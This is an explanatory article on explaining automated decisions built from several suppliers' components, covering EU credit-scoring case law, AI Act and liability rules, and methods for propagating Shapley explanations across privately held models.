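# Tracing the behaviour of AI systems built from several suppliers' components

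## A refused phone contract and the legal duty to explain a bought-in credit score

An Austrian mobile phone company refused a customer, called CK in the court papers, a contract that would have cost her €10 a month. The company relied on an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria (D&B, then called Bisnode Austria), a firm that specialises in credit checks, which rated her a bad risk even for that sum. The phone company was the operator, meaning the organisation that runs an automated system and acts on its output. D&B was the supplier, and its credit score was the component, or separately supplied part, that decided the outcome. CK spent more than five years trying to find out why she had been rated a bad risk, and her case reached the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), the EU's highest court. *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the court's judgment of 27 February 2025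 in case C-203/22, sets out what an explanation of such an assessment must contain.

### The refusal and the answers CK received

CK complained to the Austrian data-protection authority, which ordered D&B, not the phone company, to give her "meaningful information about the logic involved" in the assessment. The phrase comes from Article 15(1)(h) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, and concerns automated decisions with serious effects on a person. D&B went to the Federal Administrative Court and argued that a trade secret protected everything beyond what it had already told her. It had provided only a score and a statement that it had given certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting".

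The court found against D&B on 23 October 2019 because CK could not work out from those two facts how the firm had forecast her behaviour, and D&B had neither supplied more information nor adequately explained why it could not. The decision became final, but D&B supplied nothing further. CK asked the City Council of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the decision, to act on it. The council refused on the ground that D&B had already done enough, and CK challenged the refusal in the Vienna Administrative Court.

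That court now had to specify what D&B must hand over, since nobody can enforce an order that only says "explain". The expert it appointed said D&B should disclose the personal data behind each factor in the score (such as date of birth, address and sex), the mathematical formula, the value it had given CK on each factor, and the intervals within which different data receive the same value. The expert also wanted a list of scores calculated under the same rule in the six months before and after CK's, to test the explanation against other results.

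A test was warranted because the score D&B had sent CK showed very good credit standing, whereas the assessment behind the refusal treated her as unable to pay €10 a month. The same calculation, using the same data and cut-off, could not produce both results. Perhaps D&B had used different data, weights or a different version of the score for the phone company, or perhaps the phone company had set an unusually high cut-off. These explanations place the cause at different points, and the judgment does not establish which is correct. The phone company could have found the conflict on its own, without the formula, by comparing what D&B had sent it with what D&B had sent CK, but it needed D&B's help to learn the cause.

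In February 2022 the Vienna court asked the CJEU how much detail makes information "meaningful", whether the person must be able to check that the explanation is true, and how far a trade secret can limit the right. The CJEU paused the case until it had decided SCHUFA, a German dispute about credit scores, and resumed it in 2024 when the Vienna court replied that the German ruling had not resolved its questions.

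### What the explanation must contain

The CJEU held that CK has a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her personal data to reach a specific result, such as a credit profile. So a general description of how D&B builds scores would not be enough, nor would an accurate explanation of a different score from the one that led to the refusal of her application. The explanation must also be concise, intelligible and easy to access.

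The CJEU derived all this from the purpose of the explanation, which is to help people use their rights under Article 22(3) of the GDPR. People subject to certain automated decisions have the right to have a human intervene, to give their own view and to contest the outcome. CK can hardly contest reasons that she does not know. She must therefore be able to tell which of her data went into the decision, and the firm must tell her even if the calculation is complex. The Court suggested that, for a credit profile, it could be enough to tell her how far a change in her data would have led to a different result.

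An invented example shows how such an explanation differs from a formula. Suppose the score is a sum of points, with 15 for CK's age band, 9 for her address and 22 for her payment history, and the phone company refuses everyone below 50. CK's total is 46, so she is refused. Disclosing the formula would mean giving her the full table of points for every age, district and history, and leaving her to work through it herself. The Court had in mind something closer to telling her that her address earned 9 points, that an address in the next band would have earned 14, and that she would have got the contract with the resulting 51 points. CK can dispute this one-sentence explanation (perhaps D&B had an old address), and it reveals very little of the table. If a model has no such table, somebody has to run it again with one input changed to see how the result differs.

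The example also shows that the facts behind a refusal can be split between two companies. D&B knows why CK scored 46, while the phone company, which set the cut-off here, knows why 46 was too low.

Disclosing the formula would not be enough, because the CJEU said that neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be sufficiently concise and intelligible. The Court also adopted the reading in the EU regulators' guidelines that the GDPR does not always require disclosure of the full algorithm. The expert in Vienna had included the formula in the list of minimum contents. The Court did not go through that list item by item, but under its reasoning CK probably could not insist on the formula.

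It is less clear how CK can know that the explanation is true. The Vienna court had asked about this directly, in a case where the supplier's account seemed to contradict the facts. Under the CJEU's ruling, CK can check the input data through her general right of access, and she can obtain the profile D&B made for the phone company if D&B never gave it to her. D&B must also explain how it reached the actual result, including why that result differs from the "equal weighting" one. But the Court did not give her the list of other people's scores, or any general right to test what the firm tells her. A short, clear and false explanation would be hard for her to detect. A statement about how different data would have changed the score is at least testable, because it predicts the score of a person with a different address, but only D&B has the means to run that test.

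### How a court weighs a trade secret

Austrian law had given D&B a strong argument for refusing access. Paragraph 4(6) of the national data-protection act excluded access, as a rule, if it would compromise a business or trade secret of the controller (the GDPR's word for the organisation that decides how and why to process personal data) or of a third party. The inclusion of third parties is dangerous in a chain of suppliers, because an operator could have refused to explain by citing its supplier's secret.

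The CJEU held that the GDPR rules out such a provision, because a member state may not decide in advance the outcome of a balancing of interests that must be done case by case. A firm that believes the explanation would reveal a trade secret or other people's data has to give the allegedly protected information to the data-protection authority or the court. That body weighs the applicant's interest against the firm's and decides whether she gets all of it or only part. Protecting the information can limit the explanation but should not leave her without one.

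The judge can also ask whether the information is a trade secret at all, since a firm's assertion does not make it one. Under the EU's trade secrets directive of 2016, information qualifies only if it is secret, it has commercial value because it is secret, and its holder has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret.

How much this helps a refused customer is debatable. *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), a commentary by consumer-law specialists, calls the ruling a first step, because consumers still cannot obtain the withheld logic directly and have to hope that an authority releases it. The law firm Arthur Cox (2025) advises companies that if they have a simple explanation ready, they may never have to show anyone their algorithm. This advice is sound, but it also points to a weakness in the procedure. The authority sees the inner workings only when someone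 presses for them, and a customer who has received a plausible explanation has little reason to do so. CK pressed for more because the explanation she received clearly did not match what had happened to her.

Another limit arises when several companies are involved, because a controller can give the judge only what it has. If CK had demanded D&B's weights from the phone company, the company would have had no secret to submit, and the judge would have had nothing to balance. The outcome therefore depends heavily on which company the law treats as having made the decision.

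### When the scoring firm counts as the decision-maker

In the German case, a lender refused a loan to a woman called OQ after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a private company that scores German consumers for banks and other businesses. The CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023) recounts that SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method in broad terms, but withheld the elements of the calculation and their weights as a trade secret. SCHUFA added that it only sent information to its contractual partners, and that they made the decisions. The data-protection commissioner of the state of Hesse declined to order SCHUFA to do more.

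The administrative court in Wiesbaden saw that if only the lender decides, OQ effectively loses her right to an explanation, even though each company's position is tenable on its own. SCHUFA would not have to explain the logic to her, because it would have decided nothing. The lender would have to explain it but could not, because it does not have the information.

On 7 December 2023 the CJEU closed that gap. It ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the company that receives it "draws strongly" on it when making, carrying out or ending a contract with the person. In OQ's case the evidence was the lender's usual practice, and Cloisters' *CJEU's first ruling on Article 22 GDPR* quotes the Court's finding that an insufficient score led "in almost all cases" to a refusal. TLT's *SCHUFA case* notes that the Court gave the same reason as the judges in Wiesbaden, that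 the bank would not have had the scoring logic to pass on.

The test is odd because whether SCHUFA has made a decision depends on what its customers do with the score afterwards. The same score may be a decision if the bank receiving it simply follows it, but only information if the bank thinks it over. The supplier may have no record of how the score was used. The operator has one, or could create one by counting how many applicants below the cut-off it accepted and how many above it refused. "Almost all" does not specify a percentage, and a company whose staff overrule the score one time in five would have a real argument that it does not draw strongly on the score.

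On my reading of the two judgments together, the phone company still has quite a lot to explain, though the Court doesn't put it that way. The division of the duty to explain is fairly easy to draw.

[Correction: the paragraph just above came out garbled and should be deleted. The text continues from here.]

The phone company still has a good deal to explain. Boardman writes in *CJEU confirms preparatory acts can be automated individual decisions* that the duty falls on the scoring firm "rather than just on the lender", so the lender has a duty too. If the phone company's software refuses everyone below a cut-off and no employee looks at the case, that refusal is itself an automated decision. The company can tell from its own files who sold it the score, what the score was, where it set the cut-off and what other data it used, but it cannot explain why the score was low.

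The right that CK won would probably not apply to either company if an employee had really weighed the score as one consideration among several. The phone company would not have drawn strongly on the score, so D&B would probably have made no decision, and the phone company's own decision would not have been solely automated.

### The AI Act: a duty on the operator, with uncertain dates

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act lets people demand an explanation from the deployer (the Act's word for the operator) when a decision that significantly and adversely affects them rests on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III. That list includes credit scoring of individuals. The decision need not be solely automated, so the right still applies if an employee was involved. But the Act requires a less detailed explanation than the one CK won. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*,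 the deployer has to explain the AI system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. A phone company could explain most of that from its own files, without knowing how D&B weighs an address.

Article 86 also does not apply where other EU law already provides the same right. BEUC's *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a position paper from the European consumer organisation, concludes that Article 86 does not apply where the GDPR right to an explanation does. It also argues that the CJEU's interpretation of "meaningful information" should apply to both rights. This is a campaigner's reading, though the similar wording of the two provisions gives it some support.

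When a score is bought in, it is harder to say who the deployer is, meaning who uses the AI system under its own authority. If D&B runs the system on its own machines and sends over a number, the phone company can argue that it uses only the number and that D&B uses the system. D&B would reply that it took no decision about the contract. SCHUFA made essentially the same argument, and the text of Article 86 does not settle it.

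The dates also leave room to dispute whether the right to an explanation in Article 86 applies yet. The Digital Omnibus on AI, a law amending the Act, took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) defers Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, which contain the rules on high-risk systems, to 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, which the deferral does not mention, and the Act became generally applicable on 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026). On paper, the right therefore already applies. But the article that classifies systems as high-risk is in the deferred part, so an operator can argue that no Annex III system is legally high-risk until December 2027 and that the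 right does not yet cover any. The amended transitional rule also helps operators, because the Act covers high-risk systems already on the market before the rules start only if their design later changes significantly. Systems meant for public authorities have a separate deadline of August 2030, but a private scoring system that is not significantly redesigned could stay outside the Act for years.

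Article 25 sets out what companies in the supply chain owe one another. Its fourth paragraph requires the provider of a high-risk system and the suppliers of its models, tools, services and components to agree in writing what information and technical access the provider will get. Suppliers of free and open-source components are exempt, unless the component is a general-purpose AI model. The second paragraph applies when a company becomes the provider in law by turning someone else's system into a high-risk one or putting its own name on an existing high-risk system. The original provider must then supply technical documentation, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give targeted access for testing, according to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25*, unless it had clearly specified that the system was not to be made high-risk. The Omnibus made breaches of either paragraph punishable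 by fines.

These rights are useful, but they belong to providers. If D&B had built its score on another firm's model, D&B could invoke Article 25 against that firm. The phone company only uses the score, so it could not invoke the article unless it rebranded or substantially modified the system. An ordinary deployer has to rely on its contract and on the instructions for use that Article 13 requires the provider to supply. The deferral to December 2027 covers both articles.

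### Product liability: evidence for the injured, nothing for the refused

The revised Product Liability Directive, Directive (EU) 2024/2853, covers products, including software, that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It deals with compensation for harm rather than a duty to explain. An injured person can claim against the manufacturer of the whole product and also against the maker of a defective component that made the product defective. A component maker can defend itself by showing that the fault lay in the design of the product that someone else built its part into.

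The Directive is interesting here mainly for its rules on missing evidence. A claimant who presents a plausible case can ask the court to order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence, with measures to protect trade secrets. If the defendant does not comply, the court presumes that the product was defective. If the claimant shows that a defect or a causal link is likely but still faces excessive difficulty proving it because of technical complexity, the court presumes it, and the defendant has to rebut the presumption. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) points to another provision that suits AI, under which the assessment of a defect takes account of a product's ability to go on learning after its release.

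The Directive would not help CK. It compensates death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property and loss of data. A lost phone contract is at most pure economic loss, and the recitals say that neither this nor discrimination can by itself give rise to liability. An operator that only uses a product is not normally liable either. But if similar presumptions had applied to CK's claim, D&B's silence after October 2019 would have counted against it. Under the GDPR, she had to litigate a second time to establish what the first case entitled her to.

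### The American rule: reasons from the company that refuses

In the United States, CK would have gone to the phone company first. If the deal counted as credit, as buying a handset in monthly instalments generally would, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, would have required the company to give specific principal reasons for the refusal or tell CK that they were available on request. Under Regulation B, it is not enough for a creditor to say that it followed its internal standards or that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score. A company with a bought-in score would find the second answer the easiest to give.

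Under a separate statute, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, a company that refuses someone because of a credit report must name the agency that supplied it and disclose the score it used, along with the key factors that lowered that score. It must also tell the applicant that the agency did not make the decision and cannot give the specific reasons for it. This is close to the opposite of SCHUFA, because the agency gives the lender a few key factors and the lender explains the refusal to the applicant.

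The required explanation is less detailed than the European one. Under the official commentary on Regulation B, a creditor need not describe how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so "length of residence" may be a sufficient reason. That would tell CK which factor to ask about, but not how much longer she would have had to live at her address.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal agency in charge of these rules, applied them to AI in two circulars. In 2022 it said that a creditor cannot excuse itself by saying that its algorithm is too complex or opaque to understand. In 2023 it added that ticking the nearest reason on a sample form is not enough if that was not the real reason. Circulars are guidance, which the bureau can withdraw without the procedure for changing a regulation. In May 2025 it withdrew 67 guidance documents in a single notice, so it is worth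 checking the current status of either circular before relying on it. The duty to give specific reasons applies even without the circulars, because it comes from the statute and Regulation B, neither of which contains an exception for complex models.

### Should the operator answer for facts it does not hold?

One argument for putting the duty on the operator is that CK had dealt with the phone company, which chose the supplier, decided how much weight to give the score, and could have switched suppliers if the score came without reasons. EU legislators have accepted this argument for consumer loans. Article 18 of the 2023 consumer credit directive requires the lender to explain an automated creditworthiness assessment, including its logic. Another argument is that operators might otherwise escape responsibility by blaming their tools. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria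 and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Dutch tax authority defended a discriminatory fraud-scoring system by arguing that no human had decided to discriminate and that the problem was a poorly understood model. The Dutch data-protection authority rejected the defence.

That precedent carries less weight here than it first appears to, because the tax authority was answering for the harm its system did, which is different from being able to explain a result. A law can make anyone answerable, but a company required to explain a result without the facts will either say nothing or guess. A guess may be worse, because a refused customer cannot tell it from an explanation. Reed and colleagues add that close monitoring generates evidence against the company that does it, so a company may prefer not to know. They would keep the user of the AI primarily responsible, but allocate responsibility along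 the chain according to what each company contributed, knew, controlled and could have prevented.

The American arrangement is the best evidence that a duty on the operator can work, and it works because another rule makes the supplier's key factors available to the operator. Without that rule, a large telecoms group might still negotiate for reasons, but a small retailer would probably have to accept the score without them. CK's history suggests caution about relying on negotiation, because D&B held the facts and still gave her nothing more after a final court decision against it.

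Each company should therefore explain the part of the decision it knows about. The phone company should answer first, say whose score it used and explain its own cut-off. D&B should explain the score to CK, directly or through the phone company, and to a judge if it claims secrecy. EU law already comes close to this when the score almost entirely determines the outcome. When the score only influences an employee's decision, Article 86 may require the phone company to describe the score's role, but no one is clearly required to explain the score itself to CK. Extending Article 25's written agreements to deployers would close much of that gap, because a phone company could then demand the main factors behind a score before using it to refuse anyone.

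## A loan decision explained across three companies' private models

A company that refuses someone because of a score bought from another firm can usually find out how much the score counted, but not why it was low. In *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values*, Chen, Lundberg and Lee (2021) proposed a way for companies to produce a joint explanation while each keeps its model secret. Their example is a bank that decides on loans using its own applicant data, a fraud score from one firm and a credit score from another. The bank is the operator, and the models that produce the two scores are components it cannot inspect.

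If the bank explains only its own model, it can tell an applicant that her credit score hurt her application, but that gives her nothing to correct. Standard explanation tools could trace the decision back to the data used to produce the score. But they work by running many altered versions of the applicant's data through the whole chain of models, so the bank would need access to the other firms' models. Scoring firms have a reason to refuse, since anyone who can run a model that often can start to copy it.

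The three researchers had outlined their solution in a workshop paper, *Explaining Models by Propagating Shapley Values of Local Components* (2019). They renamed the method from DeepSHAP to G-DeepSHAP in the peer-reviewed version, *Explaining a series of models by propagating Shapley values* (2022).

### Dividing an output among its inputs

The method rests on the Shapley value, which the game theorist Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 as a way to divide what a group achieves among its members. Let the members join one at a time and note how much the total changes when each one joins. Repeat this for every possible order of joining, then average the changes for each member. For member $i$ of a group $N$ with $n$ members, this gives

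$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

where $v(S)$ is what the members in $S$ achieve without the others.

In a loan model, the members are the features (income, debts and so on) and the total is the model's output. Most models need a value for every feature, so the method fills in each "absent" feature with the value from a baseline, which is another applicant used for comparison.

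Suppose a model gives the baseline applicant a 0.80 chance of repaying. Substituting only our applicant's lower income reduces that to 0.70, substituting only her higher debts reduces it to 0.60, and substituting both reduces it to 0.40. If we substitute income first, it accounts for -0.10 and debts for -0.30. If we substitute debts first, each accounts for -0.20. The averages over the two orders are -0.15 for income and -0.25 for debts.

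These add up to -0.40, exactly the gap between the two applicants. The name for this property is efficiency:

$$\sum_i \phi_i = f(x^e) - f(x^b)$$

Here $f$ is the model, $x^e$ the applicant and $x^b$ the baseline. The Shapley value is the only method that combines efficiency with two other properties. A feature that never changes the total gets a contribution of zero. If a feature always adds at least as much in one model as in another, its contribution is at least as large in the first model.

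That uniqueness holds only for a given definition of an absent feature, and there are several. Sundararajan and Najmi (2020), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, examined a version that averages the output over people who share the applicant's remaining features. On diabetes data with ten features, it gave non-zero contributions to seven that the model did not use. A lender using that version could tell an applicant that her postcode had counted against her when the model ignored postcodes.

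Chen and colleagues avoid this by taking the missing values straight from the baseline, whatever values the other features have, so a feature the model doesn't use always gets zero. But the model then has to process some combinations that no real person could have, such as a 20-year-old with a 30-year-old bank account. *RelShap* (2026) gives an example of a refused loan whose explanation changes substantially when the method allows only combinations that are possible in the lender's database.

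The explanation also depends on the choice of baseline. Chen and colleagues explained a model's forecast that a 74-year-old man would die within 15 years. His age and sex mattered most when he was compared with the general population. When he was compared with other older men, his sex no longer mattered, his age mattered less and his physical activity mattered much more. A lender can similarly compare a refused applicant with all applicants or only with those it accepted. Chen and colleagues also show that a single "average" applicant is the wrong baseline for most models. The correct procedure is to calculate the contributions against many baselines, one at a time, and average the results. These averages add up to the difference between the output for the applicant and the average output for the baselines.

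### Passing contributions back to the scorers

To get from the bank's model to the data behind a score, the method uses the rescale rule. The rule comes from DeepLIFT, an earlier technique for explaining a neural network layer by layer, and Chen and colleagues extended it to whole models of different types. For one baseline, the contribution of feature $j$ to the bank's output is

$$\psi_j = \phi_j \times \frac{\psi_{\text{score}}}{s(x^e) - s(x^b)}$$

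where $\phi_j$ is the feature's contribution to the score, $\psi_{\text{score}}$ is the score's contribution to the bank's output, and the denominator is the difference between the applicant's score and the baseline's. The fraction works like an exchange rate, because it gives the value of one point of score in units of the bank's output. If the two scores are equal, the rule sets the fraction to zero.

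The companies would go through the following steps:

1. All three agree on a set of baseline applicants. Each scorer gives the bank its scores for them and for the refused applicant.
2. For each baseline, the bank divides the change in its output among its own features and the two scores.
3. The bank sends each scorer the contribution of that firm's score.
4. Each scorer divides the change in its score among the features it used, then converts these contributions at the exchange rate.
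5. The scorers send the converted contributions back, and the bank averages them over the baselines and adds its own features.

Each company keeps its model in-house, but the scorer learns how heavily the bank relied on its score for this applicant, and the bank learns which features the scorer used.

Efficiency holds across the whole chain. A scorer's contributions add up to the change in its score, so after conversion they add up to the amount the bank sent. Chen and colleagues prove this for a chain of any length. The firms can use different explanation techniques, provided that each has the efficiency property.

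### One refusal in numbers

In an invented case, the bank's output for an applicant is 0.20 below the baseline. The bank finds that the credit score accounts for -0.12, the fraud score for -0.04 and income for -0.04. The applicant's credit score is 60 points below the baseline's, and the credit scorer attributes 45 of those points to a late payment and 15 to the age of her account. Each point is worth 0.12 / 60 = 0.002, so the late payment receives -0.09 and the account age -0.03. (The fraud scorer would divide its -0.04 in the same way.)

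Now suppose the credit scorer uses a different baseline, an applicant who scored 90 points more than ours, and attributes 60 points of the difference to the late payment and 30 to the account age. At the bank's rate of 0.002 per point, these become -0.12 and -0.06. The credit score now accounts for -0.18 instead of -0.12, so the attributions add up to -0.26 when the change is only -0.20.

The bank would notice that error, but not if the scorer calculated the exchange rate itself, because the scorer would divide 0.12 by its own 90 points.

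| | Shared baseline | Scorer's baseline, bank's rate | Scorer's baseline, scorer's rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late payment | -0.09 | -0.12 | -0.08 |
| Account age | -0.03 | -0.06 | -0.04 |
| Fraud score | -0.04 | -0.04 | -0.04 |
| Income | -0.04 | -0.04 | -0.04 |
| Total | -0.20 | -0.26 | -0.20 |

The total in the last column is right, but the explanation mixes two comparisons with different people. So the bank should calculate the rate, or at least ask for the baseline score the scorer used.

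Even with a shared baseline, the contributions can add up to the correct total but be divided wrongly between the features. Suppose the baseline's credit score is 700 and the applicant's is 640, and the bank takes off 0.12 for any score below 660. The late payment alone would bring her down to 655 and trigger the deduction. The account age alone would bring her down to 685, which would not trigger it. The Shapley values for the whole chain are therefore -0.12 for the late payment and zero for the account age, but the rescale rule still gives -0.09 and -0.03, so she would hear that her account was too new even though its age had made no difference.

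This happens because the rule gives every point of the score the same value. Chen and colleagues acknowledged in the workshop paper that this is an approximation. The appendix to the 2021 version proves that it is exact if every model in the chain is linear, but lenders' models often are not. In the workshop paper, Chen and colleagues also tested a variant of another DeepLIFT rule, which treats the features that push a score up separately from those that push it down. This variant came much closer to the true Shapley values on a toy function, but they used the simpler rule for the loan test.

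### The test on home-equity loans

That test used anonymised applications from real homeowners for a line of credit secured on their homes. FICO, the American credit-scoring company, had released them for a competition on explainable models. The task was to predict whether an applicant would repay within two years.

Chen and colleagues simulated the three companies by dividing 22 features among three models that they trained themselves. The "fraud scorer" received three features about when applicants had opened accounts, the "credit scorer" received nine about their payment record, and the "bank" received the remaining ten plus the other two models' scores. The bank and the fraud scorer used boosted trees (many small decision trees whose results are added together), and the credit scorer used a neural network. The researchers trained all three models to predict repayment, so the fraud scorer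 did not predict fraud.

The bank's model had an area under the ROC curve of 0.681, which is modest for a lender. This measure is the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen good applicant above a randomly chosen bad one, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. The figure measures only the quality of the bank's predictions, and an explanation can accurately describe a mediocre model.

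The researchers explained the loan decisions for 1,000 applicants, using 100 baselines for each, and compared their method with three tools that had full access to all three models. LIME fits a simple linear model to the outputs for random points near the applicant. KernelSHAP runs the model on a sample of feature combinations and estimates the Shapley values by regression. IME also estimates Shapley values by sampling. All three tools need to approximate because 22 features have about 4.2 million combinations for every baseline.

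To test an explanation's accuracy, the researchers took the five features it ranked as most helpful to an applicant, replaced their values with reference values and measured how far the bank's output fell. They did the same with the five features ranked as most harmful, which should raise the output. G-DeepSHAP was about as accurate as KernelSHAP and IME, the best of the other tools, and several orders of magnitude faster. It was about ten times as fast as LIME and much more accurate.

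This is good evidence that the method finds the features that matter, without the access that rival methods needed. It is weaker evidence about exactly how much each feature contributed, because a test that replaces five features at once would probably not detect a shift of a few hundredths from a late payment to an account age.

The bank's own explanation ranked the fraud score and the credit score as extremely important, but it did not show which features lay behind them. Tracing the contributions back through the scorers revealed the time since the applicant's oldest account was opened behind the fraud score, and the time since the last missed payment behind the credit score. Oddly, a *low* number of months since a missed payment counted in the applicant's favour, probably because the dataset uses negative codes for people with no missed payment on record, and a model treats these as very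 small numbers. An applicant who received the raw result might conclude that a recent missed payment helps, and only a firm that knew the coding could correct that impression.

The original data included one real score bought from an outside supplier, a feature called ExternalRiskEstimate, which the researchers removed because it was opaque. That was reasonable for an experiment, but it meant the test covered only scores whose makers were certain to cooperate. *Informationally Compressive Anonymization* (2026), a newer paper, traces a credit prediction back through a two-part model to the applicant's original features, but the prominent ones include scores from external sources, which are still unexplained.

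### What a contribution can tell the applicant

The EU's highest court suggested that it could be enough to tell a refused customer how different data would have changed the result, but a Shapley contribution does not show this. In the example with the cut-off at 660, the rescale rule gives the late payment -0.09, but removing the late payment would raise the applicant's score to 685 and restore the full 0.12. To find this out, the credit scorer would have to run its model once more without the late payment, and the bank would have to run its own once more on the new score. Neither firm would have to reveal its model. This is also a better check on the explanation than the total, because it changes only one input.

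The contribution of -0.09 describes the arithmetic of two models. It does not show whether late payments make people less likely to repay, or whether late payments and failure to repay both result from something else, such as losing a job. If the applicant acts on the explanation by paying off a card early, she may also change several other features.

Chen and colleagues recommend their method mainly for finding faults in models and suggesting questions for further study. It does not guarantee all the axioms that exact methods satisfy. One of these is implementation invariance, which requires two models that always give the same outputs to receive the same explanation. When the stakes are high, they prefer exact methods or simpler models. But they add that both may be infeasible when several companies own the models. Their approximation may then be the best option even for high-stakes decisions,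 where customers most need a reliable answer.

Another reason for caution is that explanations of the same prediction can change between runs. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, explained the same credit predictions five times with KernelSHAP, drawing 100 new baselines each time. With one type of neural network and a large set of borrowers, the most important feature differed in 42.9% of the pairs of runs. On a much smaller German credit dataset, the most important feature stayed the same in about 96–97% of runs, so the problem depends heavily on the data and the model. Part of the variation may also come from KernelSHAP's own sampling.

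G-DeepSHAP gives the same answer every time if the baselines stay the same, but this hides the fact that another set of 100 might have put a different reason first. Chen and colleagues found that 1,000 baselines gave consistent results, so companies would do well to use more than the 100 in the loan test. G-DeepSHAP's speed makes it easier to use more baselines. By comparison, Hwang and colleagues needed about 24 hours on one specialised processor to explain 9,000 borrowers once with KernelSHAP, or roughly ten seconds each.

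A correct explanation may not improve the decision either. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026) tested eight versions of Shapley explanations with 37 people, including professional fraud analysts, who made 3,735 case reviews. The cases included applications from the same home-equity dataset. None made the reviewers more accurate, but several versions made them more confident. The version closest to G-DeepSHAP, which fills in absent features from a sample of real cases, had little effect on confidence. A version that compared each case with a single average case raised confidence considerably. A bank that gives its loan officers such explanations should therefore check whether the officers catch more mistakes, because they may only become more confident in the score.

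### Getting the scorers to take part

The exchange works only if every firm takes part and uses the same baselines. Using the same baselines was easy in the experiment because one team held all the data. Real companies would need 100 or more people on whom all three hold records. They would have to share the identities of customers unrelated to the case, or agree on invented applicants.

Cooperation is harder to arrange. If the scorer were as unwilling as Dun & Bradstreet Austria, the bank's explanation would stop at the score. There is little sign that firms have an established way to explain decisions together. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) finds few or no standards for explanations that cross company boundaries, and *Interplay between Federated Learning and Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a review of research on models trained across several organisations,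 found no version of SHAP designed for data spread over several centres. The closest recent work, *From Economic Explanation to Performance Improvement in Machine-Learning Portfolios* (2026), passes contributions down a chain of investment calculations, but the calculations do not have separate owners.

*ExplainerPFN* (2026) estimates Shapley-style contributions from the data alone, so it can be used when a supplier refuses access to its model. A bank could use it to look for suspicious patterns in the scores it buys. The estimate would probably not satisfy the European court, because it shows what a typical model would do with such data rather than how the supplier's model treated the applicant.

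A scorer that does cooperate may reveal more than it intends. *SoK* (2026), a survey of privacy attacks, describes how an attacker can learn the relationship between inputs and Shapley explanations, then use it to reconstruct another person's private data from their explanation. Researchers have shown that this reconstruction can be perfect for a linear model with exact Shapley values. The bank might thus learn facts from the credit file that it never bought. *Mitigating Explanation Leakage in Financial Fraud Detection Systems* (2026) tests a defence that adds random noise to the contributions without changing the predictions. In a chain of companies, the noise would generally stop the contributions from adding up, so the bank would lose its simplest check. According to *AI Supply Chains* (2025), errors in what each firm passes on can also compound as a chain grows.

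The scorer could also cheat by explaining a more presentable model than the one it used, or by choosing the settings that produce the most harmless reasons. Yadav, Laufer and colleagues (2025) point out in *ExpProof* that a bank has a motive to do this, because an honest explanation could help a refused applicant prove discrimination. Their system makes the model's owner commit in advance to one secret set of weights. With each explanation, the owner supplies a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic certificate that the explanation was calculated correctly using those weights. The proof reveals nothing else about the weights. For small neural networks, producing a proof took at most 1.5 minutes and checking it 0.12 seconds.

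ExpProof covers LIME explanations of one company's model. Nobody has yet shown it working with the rescale rule, where each scorer would have to prove its own part and the bank would have to prove the contributions it sent out. If the proof also covered the score the operator had used, ExpProof could settle a dispute like the Austrian one, in which the score the customer received did not fit the refusal. It would not reveal an error in the data, so a proof would still pass if the late payment in the applicant's file belonged to someone else.

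## A hiring tool built on a chain of services, and how errors in explanations grow

In the loan experiment, one team built all three models and could carefully calculate every company's part of the explanation. Separate companies usually estimate their parts from a limited number of test runs, so each part is slightly wrong before the next company uses it. In *AI Supply Chains*, Aspen Hopkins, Sarah Cen and four colleagues ask how these errors build up as a chain gets longer.

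In this example, a hiring tool relies on outside services. One service turns a scanned CV into text, another extracts facts such as employers and dates, and a third predicts how good the candidate is. The tool then recommends whether to hire. The employer that runs the tool, called the operator, owes a rejected candidate a reason even though it can examine only the last model. *Adapting for AI*, a set of lecture slides (Cen, 2025), describes how the firms could cooperate. Each supplier would return its result with an explanation of it in terms of the original application. The next firm would use the results to produce its own output and the explanations to explain that output.

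### Local linear explanations and the chain rule

The firms in the study exchange local linear explanations. To make one, a firm changes the candidate's data slightly in many random ways, runs its model each time, and finds the linear formula that best predicts how the output changes. For a model $g$ and input $z$, this is

$$E_\delta(g,z) = \arg\min_W \; \mathbb{E}_u \big\| g(z+\delta u) - g(z) - W^\top(\delta u) \big\|^2$$

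where $u$ is a random point in a ball of radius 1 and $\delta$ sets how far the test cases may be from the candidate. $W$ holds a slope for each input. As $\delta$ shrinks, the slopes approach the derivatives of the model at $z$. (The published formula has $W^\top u$ at the end, but the proof needs the version given here, because otherwise the slopes would shrink along with $\delta$.)

The best-known tool of this kind is LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), one of the rival methods in the loan experiment. According to the university lecture *Responsible AI by Design*, LIME gives more weight to the altered copies closest to the original and uses only a few features in its linear formula. It needs only a model's outputs, so it works on any model that someone can query.

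The Shapley contributions in the loan case compared the applicant with other people, whereas a slope describes what a small change to her own data would do.

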